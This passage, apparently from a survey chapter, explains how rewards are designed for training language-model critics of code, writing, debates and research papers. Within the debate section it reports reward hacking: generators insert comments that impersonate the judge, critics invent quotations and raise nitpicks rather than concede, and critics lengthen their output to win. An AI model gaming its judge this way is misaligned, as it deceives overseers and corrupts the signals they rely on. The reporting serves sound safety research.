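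GRPO would normally cancel the difference between 0.6 and 0.8, but this method calculates the weights for answers and critiques together, so the size of the reward matters.

### Penalties for approving faulty programs

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Arbiter to judge solutions to competitive programming problems. If it rejects a program, it also has to write code that generates an input on which the program fails. A correct rejection earns a reward of up to 1 if the program does fail on that input, and at most 0.2 otherwise. The critic also gets the full reward of 1 for approving a correct program.

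This reward discourages unsupported objections, but it also encourages the critic to approve programs when it suspects a bug that it can't demonstrate. If wrong verdicts earn nothing, approving such a program pays more than rejecting it whenever the program has more than about a 17% chance of being right. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for approving a faulty program, which raises this threshold to about 41%. These are the results on their hard test problems, with counts calculated from the published percentages:

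| | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approvals that were correct | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Share of correct programs approved | 76.7% | 62.9% |
| Faulty programs approved (of 420) | 46 | 31 |
| Correct programs rejected (of 210) | 49 | 78 |

The penalty caught 15 more faulty programs but also caused 29 more false alarms. Deng and colleagues left it out of the final version. They point out that approving a faulty program can end revision too early, while rejecting a correct one can discard a good solution.

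### Rewards for whole lists of flaws

When a critique lists several flaws, the reward can measure precision and recall directly. *PaperCritic* uses their F1 score, and removing parts of this reward shows how strongly each part affects the critic:

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Precision only | 65.0% | 10.3% |
| F1 score without the check that each point is sound | 13.1% | 53.0% |

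When the critic was rewarded for precision alone, it kept to safe points and missed nine tenths of the reference flaws. Removing the soundness check led it to cover slightly more of those flaws but fill its reviews with bad points.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but missed flaws and false alarms may not matter equally in a particular use. Claude Opus 5, without task-specific training, had lower precision (29.3%) but much higher recall (73.8%), which some readers might prefer. The recall advantage is uncertain, because the figure fell to 54.2% when a different model did the grading. An F1 reward also gives no credit for an empty review, so a critic trained on it alone can't learn when to leave a review empty.

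### Length penalties

A reward for covering more points can encourage long critiques even when most of the extra text is useless. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a code review for the share of checklist items it meets. Because longer reviews tend to meet more items by chance, it multiplies the reward by a factor that falls gradually as the review gets longer. For example, a short review that meets 6 of 10 items with a factor of 1 would earn 0.6, while a long one that meets 7 with a factor of 0.8 would earn 0.56.

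Penalising the reasoning before the critique has a different effect, because the critic may need that reasoning to find the flaw. Deng and colleagues subtracted 0.6 from the reward of an unusually long attempt only if it succeeded and at least a quarter of the attempts at the same program tied for the highest reward. This protected rare successes on difficult programs from the penalty.

When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the median length first fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, which saved time without hurting the results. As the length fell further to 12,900, the share of faulty programs for which the critic found a failing input dropped from 62.3% to 59.1%. Deng and colleagues therefore switched the penalty on and off during training, so that the critic had periods when it could search for longer.

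## Rewards for critiques of open-ended writing and arguments

Open-ended writing, such as a love poem, has no unit tests or answer key, so researchers cannot reward correct verdicts or count how many answers a critique repairs or damages. They usually ask a model to judge quality instead. Unlike a unit test, which can also be wrong, the judge can be swayed by confident wording. If the judge's score is the only measure of progress, researchers cannot tell whether a critic has improved or has only learned to please the judge. Xu and colleagues limited ReCrit to questions with fixed answers and say that open-ended tasks would need stronger judges.

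The substitutes for a test differ in what they measure:

| What the reward measures | What the judge reads | What the reward can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the critique | question, answer and critique | whether a generator can use the advice |
| Quality of the revision | original answer and revision | whether the critique caused the improvement |
| Points on a written rubric | any of these texts, one criterion at a time | anything the rubric leaves out |
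| Outcome of a debate | arguments from both sides | whether the winner was right or only persuasive |

### RCO: judging the revision

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* presents refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO), which rewards a critique based on the revisions it leads to. The researchers collected answers from four Llama models on dialogue, summarisation, question answering, maths and code. For each of 8,000 answers, the critic wrote four critiques, and the model that had written the answer produced five revisions for each critique. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then compared every revision with the original answer in both orders, because judges tend to favour a particular position.

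Each comparison scores 1 if the judge picks the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it picks the original. The reward $u_i$ of critique $i$ is the average of its ten scores. Suppose the judge picks four of the five revisions in both orders, but for the fifth it picks whichever text comes first. The critique then has nine wins and one loss, so $u = 0.9$.

Training starts from the usual goal of a high reward with a KL penalty. The best possible critic for that goal multiplies the starting probability of each critique by $e^{u_i/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ keeps the probabilities summing to 1. RCO estimates $Z$ from the $N=4$ critiques of the same answer and minimises the squared distance from this target:

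$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\pi(c_i\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(c_i\mid x,y)}+\log Z-\frac{u_i}{\beta}\right)^{2},\qquad Z\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{u_i/\beta}$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the four critiques earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, then $\log Z$ is about 7.77, and the loss begins at 2.18. The targets are:

| Reward | $u/\beta-\log Z$ | Target change in probability |
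|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.23 | 3.4 times as likely |
| 0.7 | −0.77 | 0.46 times as likely |
| 0.5 (two critiques) | −2.77 | 0.06 times as likely |

The second critique becomes less likely even though the judge preferred most of its revisions, because the first did better. DPO would use only which critique won, while this loss also uses the size of the difference. But the loss is sensitive to chance. If one revision changes from a clear win to a clear loss, $u$ falls by 0.2, and the critique's target falls by a factor of about 7 relative to the others. The researchers concede that five revisions may be too few for a good estimate, although results were only slightly worse with two critiques per answer and one revision of each.

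### RCO against direct preferences

For comparison, the researchers had the same judge choose the better of two critiques without seeing any revision, and trained critics on these choices with DPO. This method needs fewer judgements per answer, so they gave it five times as many answers. GPT-4 then compared revisions with original answers on new prompts. The table shows how often it preferred the revision, in percent, with ties counted as half:

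| Critic | Before training | Direct preferences | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

When the generators revised without any critique, GPT-4 preferred the revision 72.6% of the time. The LLaMA-2-7B critic therefore didn't help before training or after training on direct preferences. After training with RCO, it even helped LLaMA-3-70B, a generator ten times its size that was not used in training. GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-3-70B's revisions 92.1% of the time with the critic's critiques and 87.5% of the time without any.

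One model judge supplied the rewards and another scored the results, so both could favour the same superficial qualities. Questions with known answers, such as the school-level word problems in GSM8K, provide a check. The generators got 42.1% of these right on their first answers and 54.4% after revising them on their own. With critiques from LLaMA-2-7B, they reached 55.3% when the critic had direct-preference training and 64.3% when it was trained with RCO. The critic's training evidently improved more than the qualities a judge favours, at least in maths.

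For open-ended writing, the best check is a small human evaluation. Three PhD students compared revisions that LLaMA-2-7B had written with help from two versions of the LLaMA-3-8B critic, using 40 answers per task. The last two columns give GPT-4's scores for the same two critics in the larger test:

| Task | People preferred RCO's revision | Tie | People preferred the direct-preference revision | GPT-4 score, direct preferences | GPT-4 score, RCO |
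|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 14 | 9 | 17 | 68.7 | 87.0 |
| Summarisation | 12 | 20 | 8 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| Question answering | 19 | 6 | 15 | 82.4 | 94.2 |
| Maths | 23 | 9 | 8 | 63.8 | 76.2 |
| Code | 27 | 7 | 6 | 70.5 | 78.3 |

(The counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

RCO's advantage in the human evaluation came mostly from maths and code. On dialogue and summarisation together it won 26 comparisons and lost 25, yet its largest lead in GPT-4's evaluation was on dialogue. GPT-4 compared revisions with original answers and covered five generators, so the two tests differ, and 40 answers is a small sample. People clearly preferred RCO's dialogue revisions to those guided by the untrained critic, by 22 to 9. Still, the evidence that RCO beats direct preferences on open-ended conversation depends on GPT-4's judgments, which the human evaluators did not share.

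The evaluation also supports judging revisions instead of critiques. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 74–80% of comparisons between revisions but only 59–63% of those between critiques. Critics trained on direct preferences tended to write fuller analyses with vaguer advice. One such critic recommended citing academic studies, and the generator, which had no access to any, made them up. A judge who reads only the critique may well approve of that advice.

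### Following the critique into the revision

RCO's judge never reads the critique. For the joint score in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, reads the request, the original answer, the critique and the revision, and gives scores from 1 to 10 for four questions:

- Does the critique identify a real and important weakness, in a way the generator can act on?
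- Did the generator follow the critique?
- Did the part that the critique addressed improve?
- Do the critique and the revision stay faithful to the request?

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this score serves as the reward. The judge is instructed to give a low score when the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

One example shows why the second question matters. Two critics reviewed a martial-arts story about calligraphy, and the same 8-billion-parameter generator revised the story using each critique. The smaller critic suggested a former rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and the generator made most of these changes. The larger critic suggested redesigning the symbolism, the rival's motives, the climax and the ending together, and the generator made only isolated parts of these changes. A judge rated the larger critic's critique higher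 on its own (9.00 against 8.33), but rated the generator's success in following it lower (3.50 against 8.75).

Critic and generator, both Qwen3-8B, train in turn for three rounds:

1. *Train the critic.* The generator stays fixed. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, the generator revises after each one, and GRPO trains the critic on the overall scores.
2. *Collect improvements.* The generator revises new answers with the updated critic's help. A judge that cannot see the critiques picks out revisions that are better than the originals.
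3. *Train the generator.* DPO trains it on 2,000 pairs of revision and original, so that it learns to write the better version at the first attempt.

The researchers compared this reward with simpler ones on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks where a model scores the answers. The untrained generator's first answers scored 72.33.

| Source of the critiques | Revisions by the untrained generator | First answers after training the generator |
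|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, not trained as a critic | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for the critique alone | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for the revision alone | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| 8B critic, joint score | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| 8B critic, joint score, trained in turn with the generator | – | 76.72 |

A second attempt without critique gained 0.97 points, so the joint-score critic's advice added about 1.8 points and the revision-only critic's about 1.1. The advantage shrinks to 0.33 points once the generator has trained on the revisions. This difference could be partly luck, because the published error margins include variation from repeated sampling of a finished model but not from repeated training.

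Training the critic and generator in turn added another 0.76 points. The researchers attribute this gain to the critic improving along with the generator, but the generator also received new revisions of its own recent answers in every round. Updating the generator three times with a fixed critic would separate the two effects.

Matching the critic to the generator seems to matter. Qwen3-8B reached 74.62 and 75.08 when trained with help from critics that had been trained for two smaller models. Both scores are below the 75.41 it reached with critiques from the larger model, which had no critic training.

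### Fluent critiques of the wrong text

The same study tested whether the generator benefits from a critique's content or merely from being told to improve. The researchers paired each answer with a critique that their trained critic had written about a different answer. These critiques were just as fluent and specific, but the revisions scored 72.88, below the 73.30 for revising with no critique, so a critique has to fit the answer to help.

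This result does not show that the judge would notice a subtler mismatch, such as a plausible complaint about a weakness the text does not have. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. When both judges had a preference between two critiques of the same answer, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time. The reward therefore does not depend on the quirks of one model, although two models can share a bias.

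Three students also compared the trained generators' writing on 50 prompts, without knowing which system had produced it. By majority vote, they preferred the generator trained with the joint-score critic to the original generator by 42 to 3, and to the one trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques by 35 to 7. They preferred training in turn to a single stage by 36 to 5. These margins make it unlikely that the critic had only learned to raise its judge's scores. But the students did not compare the joint score with the two simpler rewards, so the evidence for preferring it to them still comes from model judges.

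### Rubrics for general writing

The reward for the critique alone in this study was the average of six rubric scores, each from 1 to 10. The rubric shows the judge's reasons, but averaging lets good style make up for a false claim. For example, a critique that complains about something the text does not contain might score 3 on faithfulness and 9 on the other five criteria. Its average of 8 would be higher than that of an accurate but plainer critique that scores 7 on every criterion. Multiplying the scores, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with its proof critiques, would reduce this problem.

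A rubric is easier to trust when it lists facts to look for. The study's second domain was reports that answer research questions, and a judge checked each report against a list of key points from reference material. The share of key points the reports covered rose from 71.9% to 75.2% with the joint-score critic and to 76.1% with training in turn. The share they contradicted fell slightly, from 1.15% to 1.03%. A judge can still misread a report, but it is unlikely to credit a missing key point just because the report is elegantly phrased. Rubrics for peer review use similar lists.

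### A reward model for summaries

Xi and colleagues adapted Critique-RL to news summaries by replacing the answer key with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The critic comments on a summary, suggests improvements and gives it a score $f$ from 1 to 10. If the reward model's score, converted to the same scale, is $s$, the first stage of training uses the reward

$$r_v=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|f-s|}{\delta}\right)$$

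where $\delta$ is the largest error that still earns anything. With $\delta=3$, for example, a critic that gives 7 to a summary that the reward model scores at 6 earns 0.67. The second stage adds the reward model's score for the revised summary.

On 1,000 test articles, the critic's average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. The summaries' average score, apparently on the reward model's original scale, was 19.69 before revision, 19.94 after revision with an untrained critic and 20.81 after revision with the trained one. The same reward model supplied the training signal and the test scores, so the experiment shows that a critic can learn to predict that model's scores and write critiques that help raise them. Xi and colleagues report no human ratings of the summaries and no revisions without a critique, so it is unclear how much the summaries improved for readers.

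### Training models to win debates

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. They hoped that each side would expose the other's errors, making it difficult to win with a false answer. If so, the judge's decision can serve as a reward without an answer key.

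In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Each side gave an opening speech, then a second speech that could answer the opponent.

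The reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. The researchers sampled two speeches at each point and used a version of DPO that accounts for how much better one was than the other. The target probability of preferring the first speech comes from the usual reward-model formula, with the difference between the two rewards multiplied by 7, so rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of 0.80.

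Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy. A control experiment trained a model to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. The judge sided with this model 36% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but became no more accurate.

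After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while the one-sided model quoted less and repeated itself more. The debater's new skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge it had never trained with, but the one-sided model's skills transferred much less well.

Rebuttal, the part of a debate closest to a critique, added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments for both answers from models that had not seen each other's speeches. One-round debates, which left no room for rebuttal, worked as well as two-round debates. Most of the benefit apparently came from comparing evidence for both answers.

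### A critic that is paid to object

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a format much closer to critic training. A generator solves a maths problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model judges. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. One model learns both roles. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

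Without a critic, the generator soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's decisions stayed accurate for much longer. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key.

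The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded and looked for ambiguities in the wording of the problem, because a concession that loses all eight votes gets no reward, while a nitpick that wins one vote gets 0.125. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and put its claims in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator rebut the critic made up for much of the weaker judge's disadvantage.

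The critic also needed a 150-word limit. In early experiments without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained this way will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, which requires an answer key, but the critic learned this only slowly.

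These experiments suggest that a critic can make a judge's score a safer reward for a generator and still write critiques that are poor reviews for human readers. They also suggest that a judge can be easier to exploit when it compares two texts. When Kenton and colleagues trained a generator by showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the preferred one, the generator exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. RCO is less exposed to this problem because it learns from a fixed set of critiques written before training. A critic trained with GRPO keeps writing new critiques, so it has more chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues have not tested debate training on open-ended tasks, where they expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones.

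### People and models as judges

The value of a debate also depends on who judges it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed non-experts debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. They did not train any models for the experiment. People chose the true statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one statement and answered questions, people's accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

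Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance. In most settings, debate did not help models as much as it helped people, who had more room to improve because many started with a false belief about the topic. But training on debates needs far more decisions than people can supply, so it relies on model judges, for which Carro and colleagues found a less consistent benefit.

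## Rewards for critiques of research

There is no test suite for a research paper, and experts often disagree about what is wrong with one. The experts who rated review points for *PaperCritic* agreed only moderately with each other. *PaperCritic* collected 23,215 points about submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 62% of them from human reviewers and the rest from a model. GPT-5.4 judged that only 55% rested on correct premises and that 27% were also serious enough to threaten a main claim. A critic that imitates such reviews will learn to make many bad points.

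Some flaws are discovered only later, and others can't be detected from the paper at all. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started from 6,018 preprints that their authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. Many withdrawal notices mentioned only "some mistakes", and filtering left 2,190 cases. The researchers then excluded papers whose problem a reader could not have detected, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data or a conflict with new observations.

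A review can also sound expert even when the reviewer has checked nothing, because a complaint such as "the baselines are limited" fits almost any paper. A useful reward has to distinguish such comments from real findings.

### Agreement with human scores

Conference reviewers give each paper a score, which a program can compare with the critic's prediction. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a review and a rating from 1 to 10. If $s$ is the average human rating and $\hat{s}$ the critic's, the main part of the rule-based reward is

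$$R_{\text{rating}}=\exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Missing sections reduce this reward. A judge model also compares the review with a reference review, in some cases a model's summary of several human ones, on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and constructiveness. The judge's reward is 1 if it prefers the critic's review and 0 otherwise. The total is the average of the two parts:

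$$R=0.5\,R_{\text{rule}}+0.5\,R_{\text{judge}}$$

With $\sigma=1$, for example, a complete review whose rating is one point off earns 0.80 if the judge prefers it and 0.30 if not.

The rating reward encourages safe guesses. A large share of the papers had average ratings between 5 and 6, and a critic that always answered 5.5 would get a reward of at least 0.88 on these (again with $\sigma=1$). When Zeng and colleagues skipped the warm start, the critic's ratings collapsed to around 6. Using fewer papers with middling ratings helped somewhat, but they still needed the warm start.

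On 472 papers from ICLR 2025, reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.34 to 0.63. The typical error was still about 1.6 points. Zeng and colleagues also trained a version with the rule-based reward alone, and a different judge model scored the reviews from 1 to 5:

| Training | Correctness of claims | Analytical depth | Actionable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 4.18 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
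| Then rule-based reward | 4.17 | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| Then rule-based and judge rewards | 4.52 | 4.18 | 4.12 |

The rule-based reward did not improve the text, which is unsurprising because that reward doesn't depend on the reasons given for the rating. The judge's reward did improve the text, but another model measured the improvement, so the result doesn't show that the critic found more real errors.

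### Authors' replies

On OpenReview, a site where several conferences publish their reviews, authors reply to each criticism. If they respond with a new experiment, the criticism was probably useful, and the reply shows what a good suggestion would have been. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, matched about 40,000 criticisms from 15,819 papers with the replies. GPT-5.4 turned each pair into a diagnosis and a set of suggestions, written as if the authors had not yet replied. The researchers trained a critic with 8 billion parameters to imitate 90% of these examples and used the rest to train it with reinforcement learning.

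Each reinforcement-learning example had its own rubric, which GPT-5.4 wrote from several of the critic's attempts and two reference answers, one by a person and one by GPT-5.4. A critique that failed any mandatory requirement received no reward. The other requirements had weights that determined the rest of the reward. A rubric for a missing comparison might require the critic to name the method missing from the comparison and the table where the result belongs.

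Ma and colleagues compared these rubrics with simpler rewards, using GPT-5.4 to score the results:

| Reward | Diagnosis: accuracy | Diagnosis: overall | Suggestions: actionability | Suggestions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One general rubric for each task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge's score without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
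| Rubric for each paper and weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Training with the general rubric gave worse results than no reinforcement learning on three of the four measures. Ma and colleagues point out that such a rubric cannot specify which evidence or experiment matters for a particular paper. The specific rubrics' lead may be partly an artefact, since GPT-5.4 wrote them, applied them in training and scored the results. Human raters assessed only the finished critic, which they compared with other systems. They slightly preferred its suggestions to GPT-5.1's (a win rate of 56.8%, with ties counted as half) but found its diagnoses no more accurate (49.6%).

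Authors' replies are also a biased record of which criticisms were right, because authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to agree to easy requests and dispute damaging ones. The *ActReview* benchmark contains only weaknesses that authors could address with a concrete revision, so it excludes flaws in the method that can't be fixed. The training data has a similar bias, so the critic probably learned least about the flaws that should get a paper rejected.

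The training examples also included no cases where the critic should have reported nothing. The critic receives a type of weakness to look for, such as insufficient theoretical justification, and should report nothing if the paper doesn't have it. On 360 pairs of a paper and a weakness it didn't have, the critic reported nothing 78.3% of the time, with about 78 false alarms. It responded to 95.4% of the weaknesses that were present.

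### Evidence in the paper

Another approach rewards the critic for tying its comments to evidence. In *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), the critic keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes as it reads. If the introduction claims that a method works across domains but the experiments cover only one, the critic records the gap. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

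A program checks each step and penalizes the critic for breaking the required format, attempting an impossible action, citing an entry that isn't in the log, or finishing before it has read all the main sections. The reward for the completed review depends on whether it has all its parts, how a judge rates its depth and grounding, and how close its score is to the human average.

The step checks confirm that a cited entry exists, but not that it is true, so two people audited 120 points from 30 reviews. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the paper. About one in six points failed at least one of these tests. The critic sometimes read a number from the wrong row or column of a table, or added an explanation that was not in the paper.

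Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from teaching the critic to complete valid reviews. Training raised the share of valid reviews from 29.2% after the warm start to 98.7%. It also raised the average quality of the valid reviews by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) penalises a critic for inventing sources. The critic searches a collection of about 593,000 computer science papers while it reviews, and loses 1 point if it cites one or more papers that the search did not return. It can receive up to 2 points for similarity to a human review, and smaller amounts for format, a sensible number of searches and consistent citations.

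The average score for sourcing rose from −0.82 to 0.86. If a review scores +1 when all its citations are traceable and −1 otherwise, the share of reviews with an untraceable citation fell from about 91% to 7%. Some of the untraceable citations may have been real papers that the model remembered, since the check accepts only search results. A more important limitation is that the check covers only the literature that the critic cites, so a review that falsely claims a paper has no control experiment incurs no penalty.

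People who compared the reviews with human-written ones did not favor careful sourcing either. They preferred InternReviewer's review 85% of the time, the untrained model's 80% of the time and GPT-5.2's 90% of the time, although GPT-5.2's sourcing score was −0.46. All the published win rates are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per system. In that case, InternReviewer won only one more comparison than the untrained model.

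### Similar scores, different findings

Fang and colleagues also ran a test that separates finding errors from resembling a reviewer. They used 115 papers from an earlier dataset that Gurevych had helped to build, each with one deliberately inserted logical error, and counted how often a critic mentioned the error among the weaknesses. All four critics in the table have 8 billion parameters and trained on the same papers:

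| Critic | Training | Average distance from human score | Inserted errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | imitation | 1.4 points | 2% |
| DeepReview | imitation | 1.4 points | 5% |
| ReviewRL (reimplemented) | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1.0 points | 17% |
| ProReviewer | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1.1 points | 27% |

(The distances are calculated from published alignment scores on another set of papers, rated from 1 to 10.)

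The imitation-trained critics predicted human scores almost as well as the others but found hardly any of the errors. Three systems built on a much larger model without reviewer training reported 15% to 21% of the errors, although their scores were further from the human ones, by 1.5 to 2.0 points. A reward for matching human scores, or for similarity to a human review, therefore mostly trains a critic to resemble a reviewer.

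This can also affect papers written by models. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CycleReviewer has supplied the reward for a second model that writes papers. Such a reward does little to train the writer to avoid errors that the reviewer doesn't notice.

Fang and colleagues trained both ProReviewer and ReviewRL with the same reward functions, so ProReviewer's lead is not evidence for a better reward. They attribute the lead mainly to the log and the way the critic investigates. But the critic recorded some of the inserted errors in its log and then left them out of the review. Saunders and colleagues had suspected a similar gap between what models recognise and what they write.

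*PaperCritic* comes closer to rewarding a critic for finding real errors. A criticism counts towards precision if a model judges it to be true and serious, whether or not any reviewer raised it. The resulting critic had a higher F1 score than versions of the same model trained to match human reviews or to write critiques that are preferred to them. That test measured the same qualities as the reward, which gave the critic an advantage. But reinforcement learning on ICLR papers also improved its results on code review, legal contracts and feedback on stories, so it probably learned more than how to score well with its graders.

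### Planted errors, corrections and retractions

Planting errors in a paper gives a critic known errors to find, as planting bugs in code did for CriticGPT. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues that AI reviewers should be tested mainly on error detection, not similarity to human reviews. *FLAWS* (2025) provides 713 examples in which a model inserted an error that undermines a key claim of a published paper. These datasets are designed for testing, but they could also supply rewards for training critics.

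Models have become better at detecting errors in papers. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which models found 7 of 13 errors planted in computer science papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, after current models had easily found a first, simpler set. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they collected. Deleting text may therefore be a good way to plant errors that are still worth training on.

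Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. With less reasoning, it made 704 comments and caught 66. The remaining comments may describe real flaws in the original papers or flaws the model invented. A reward that counted only the planted errors caught would encourage the critic to comment on everything.

One remedy would be to show the critic both the original and the altered version of a paper. An objection that is right about the altered passage is wrong about the original, so the reward could include a penalty for raising it there.

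Corrected and retracted papers provide naturally occurring errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors in equations or proofs that had led to a correction or retraction. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors without any special search procedure. The paper concludes that one automated check per submission would have caught most of them in advance.

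As in code review, false alarms matter most when serious flaws are rare. If 2% of submissions contained a serious error, and a critic flagged half of those and 10% of the rest, about nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

Some models do far worse than that. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost every article. Many published articles do contain mistakes, but a model that almost always answers yes can't help an editor decide which papers to recheck. Stronger models may be more selective.

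Retractions are also a problematic source of rewards because a model's pretraining data may include the retraction notices. The model could then be rewarded for recalling a paper's flaw, even if it couldn't find a similar one in a new paper.

### Results of later experiments

Running a machine learning idea can often settle a disagreement about it. The critics in *Verify Less, Evolve More* read a task, a summary of the current program and a proposed change, then predict whether the change will improve the result, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The researchers ran the program with and without the change to find the correct answer, then trained the critics with a verdict reward.

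On about 1,500 held-out examples, the 9-billion-parameter critic was right 60.7% of the time and the 35-billion-parameter critic 63.3%, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test set puts Gemini at a disadvantage, because Gemini had failed all of its first eight attempts on about two thirds of the examples, compared with 56% in the full collection. Reweighting the published results to match that share gives about 63% and 65% for the critics and 51% for Gemini, so both critics are still clearly ahead.

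The form of the critique affected training. The successful critics had to compare the two programs on a fixed list of criteria for each task, but could decide how much each criterion mattered. A 9-billion-parameter critic that reasoned freely did about as well after the warm start, at 54.6%, but fell to 40.3% during reinforcement learning as its analyses became shorter and more superficial.

The researchers then used the critics to reward another model for proposing ideas. The critic wrote 16 critiques of each idea. If no more than three disagreed with the majority verdict, that verdict determined the reward. Otherwise, the researchers ran the idea. Only 36.3% of ideas needed a run, so a budget of 10,000 runs lasted for about 110 training steps instead of 40.

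| Training of the model that proposes ideas | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 | 18.67 |
| Every idea run, about 40 steps | 19.57 | 19.29 |
| Critic decides the clear cases, about 110 steps | 25.21 | 24.55 |

(The scores are averages over 11 areas of machine learning.)

The additional steps evidently outweighed the accuracy lost by skipping runs. Some wrong rewards still got through, since this threshold catches only about 70% of the critic's errors on the test set. The saving also doesn't account for writing 16 critiques per idea.

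In a further experiment, the 35-billion-parameter critic supplied all the rewards, and the researchers ran none of the proposed ideas during training. The proposing model generally improved over up to 160 steps on two tasks, clustering and graph generation. The paper shows this only as curves, and the critic had trained on both tasks. A biology task new to the critic was tested only in a 40-step experiment, where more critiques per idea brought modest gains. It is therefore unclear whether the critic could guide long training on unfamiliar tasks, or whether the proposing model would learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

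Rewards based on experimental results test a critic's predictions more directly than any human review can, but like other verdict rewards, they don't test the critic's reasons. They also depend on whether a score goes up, and a flawed experiment can raise the score, for example if test data leaks into training.

### Alignment research

Judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion is especially important in alignment research, where researchers often have to decide how to measure success. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a test of this ability because they expect automated alignment research to depend on it. They took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and used a model to plant a flaw in each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Some of the altered designs tune one method more than its rival, and others use a measure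 that doesn't match the claim.

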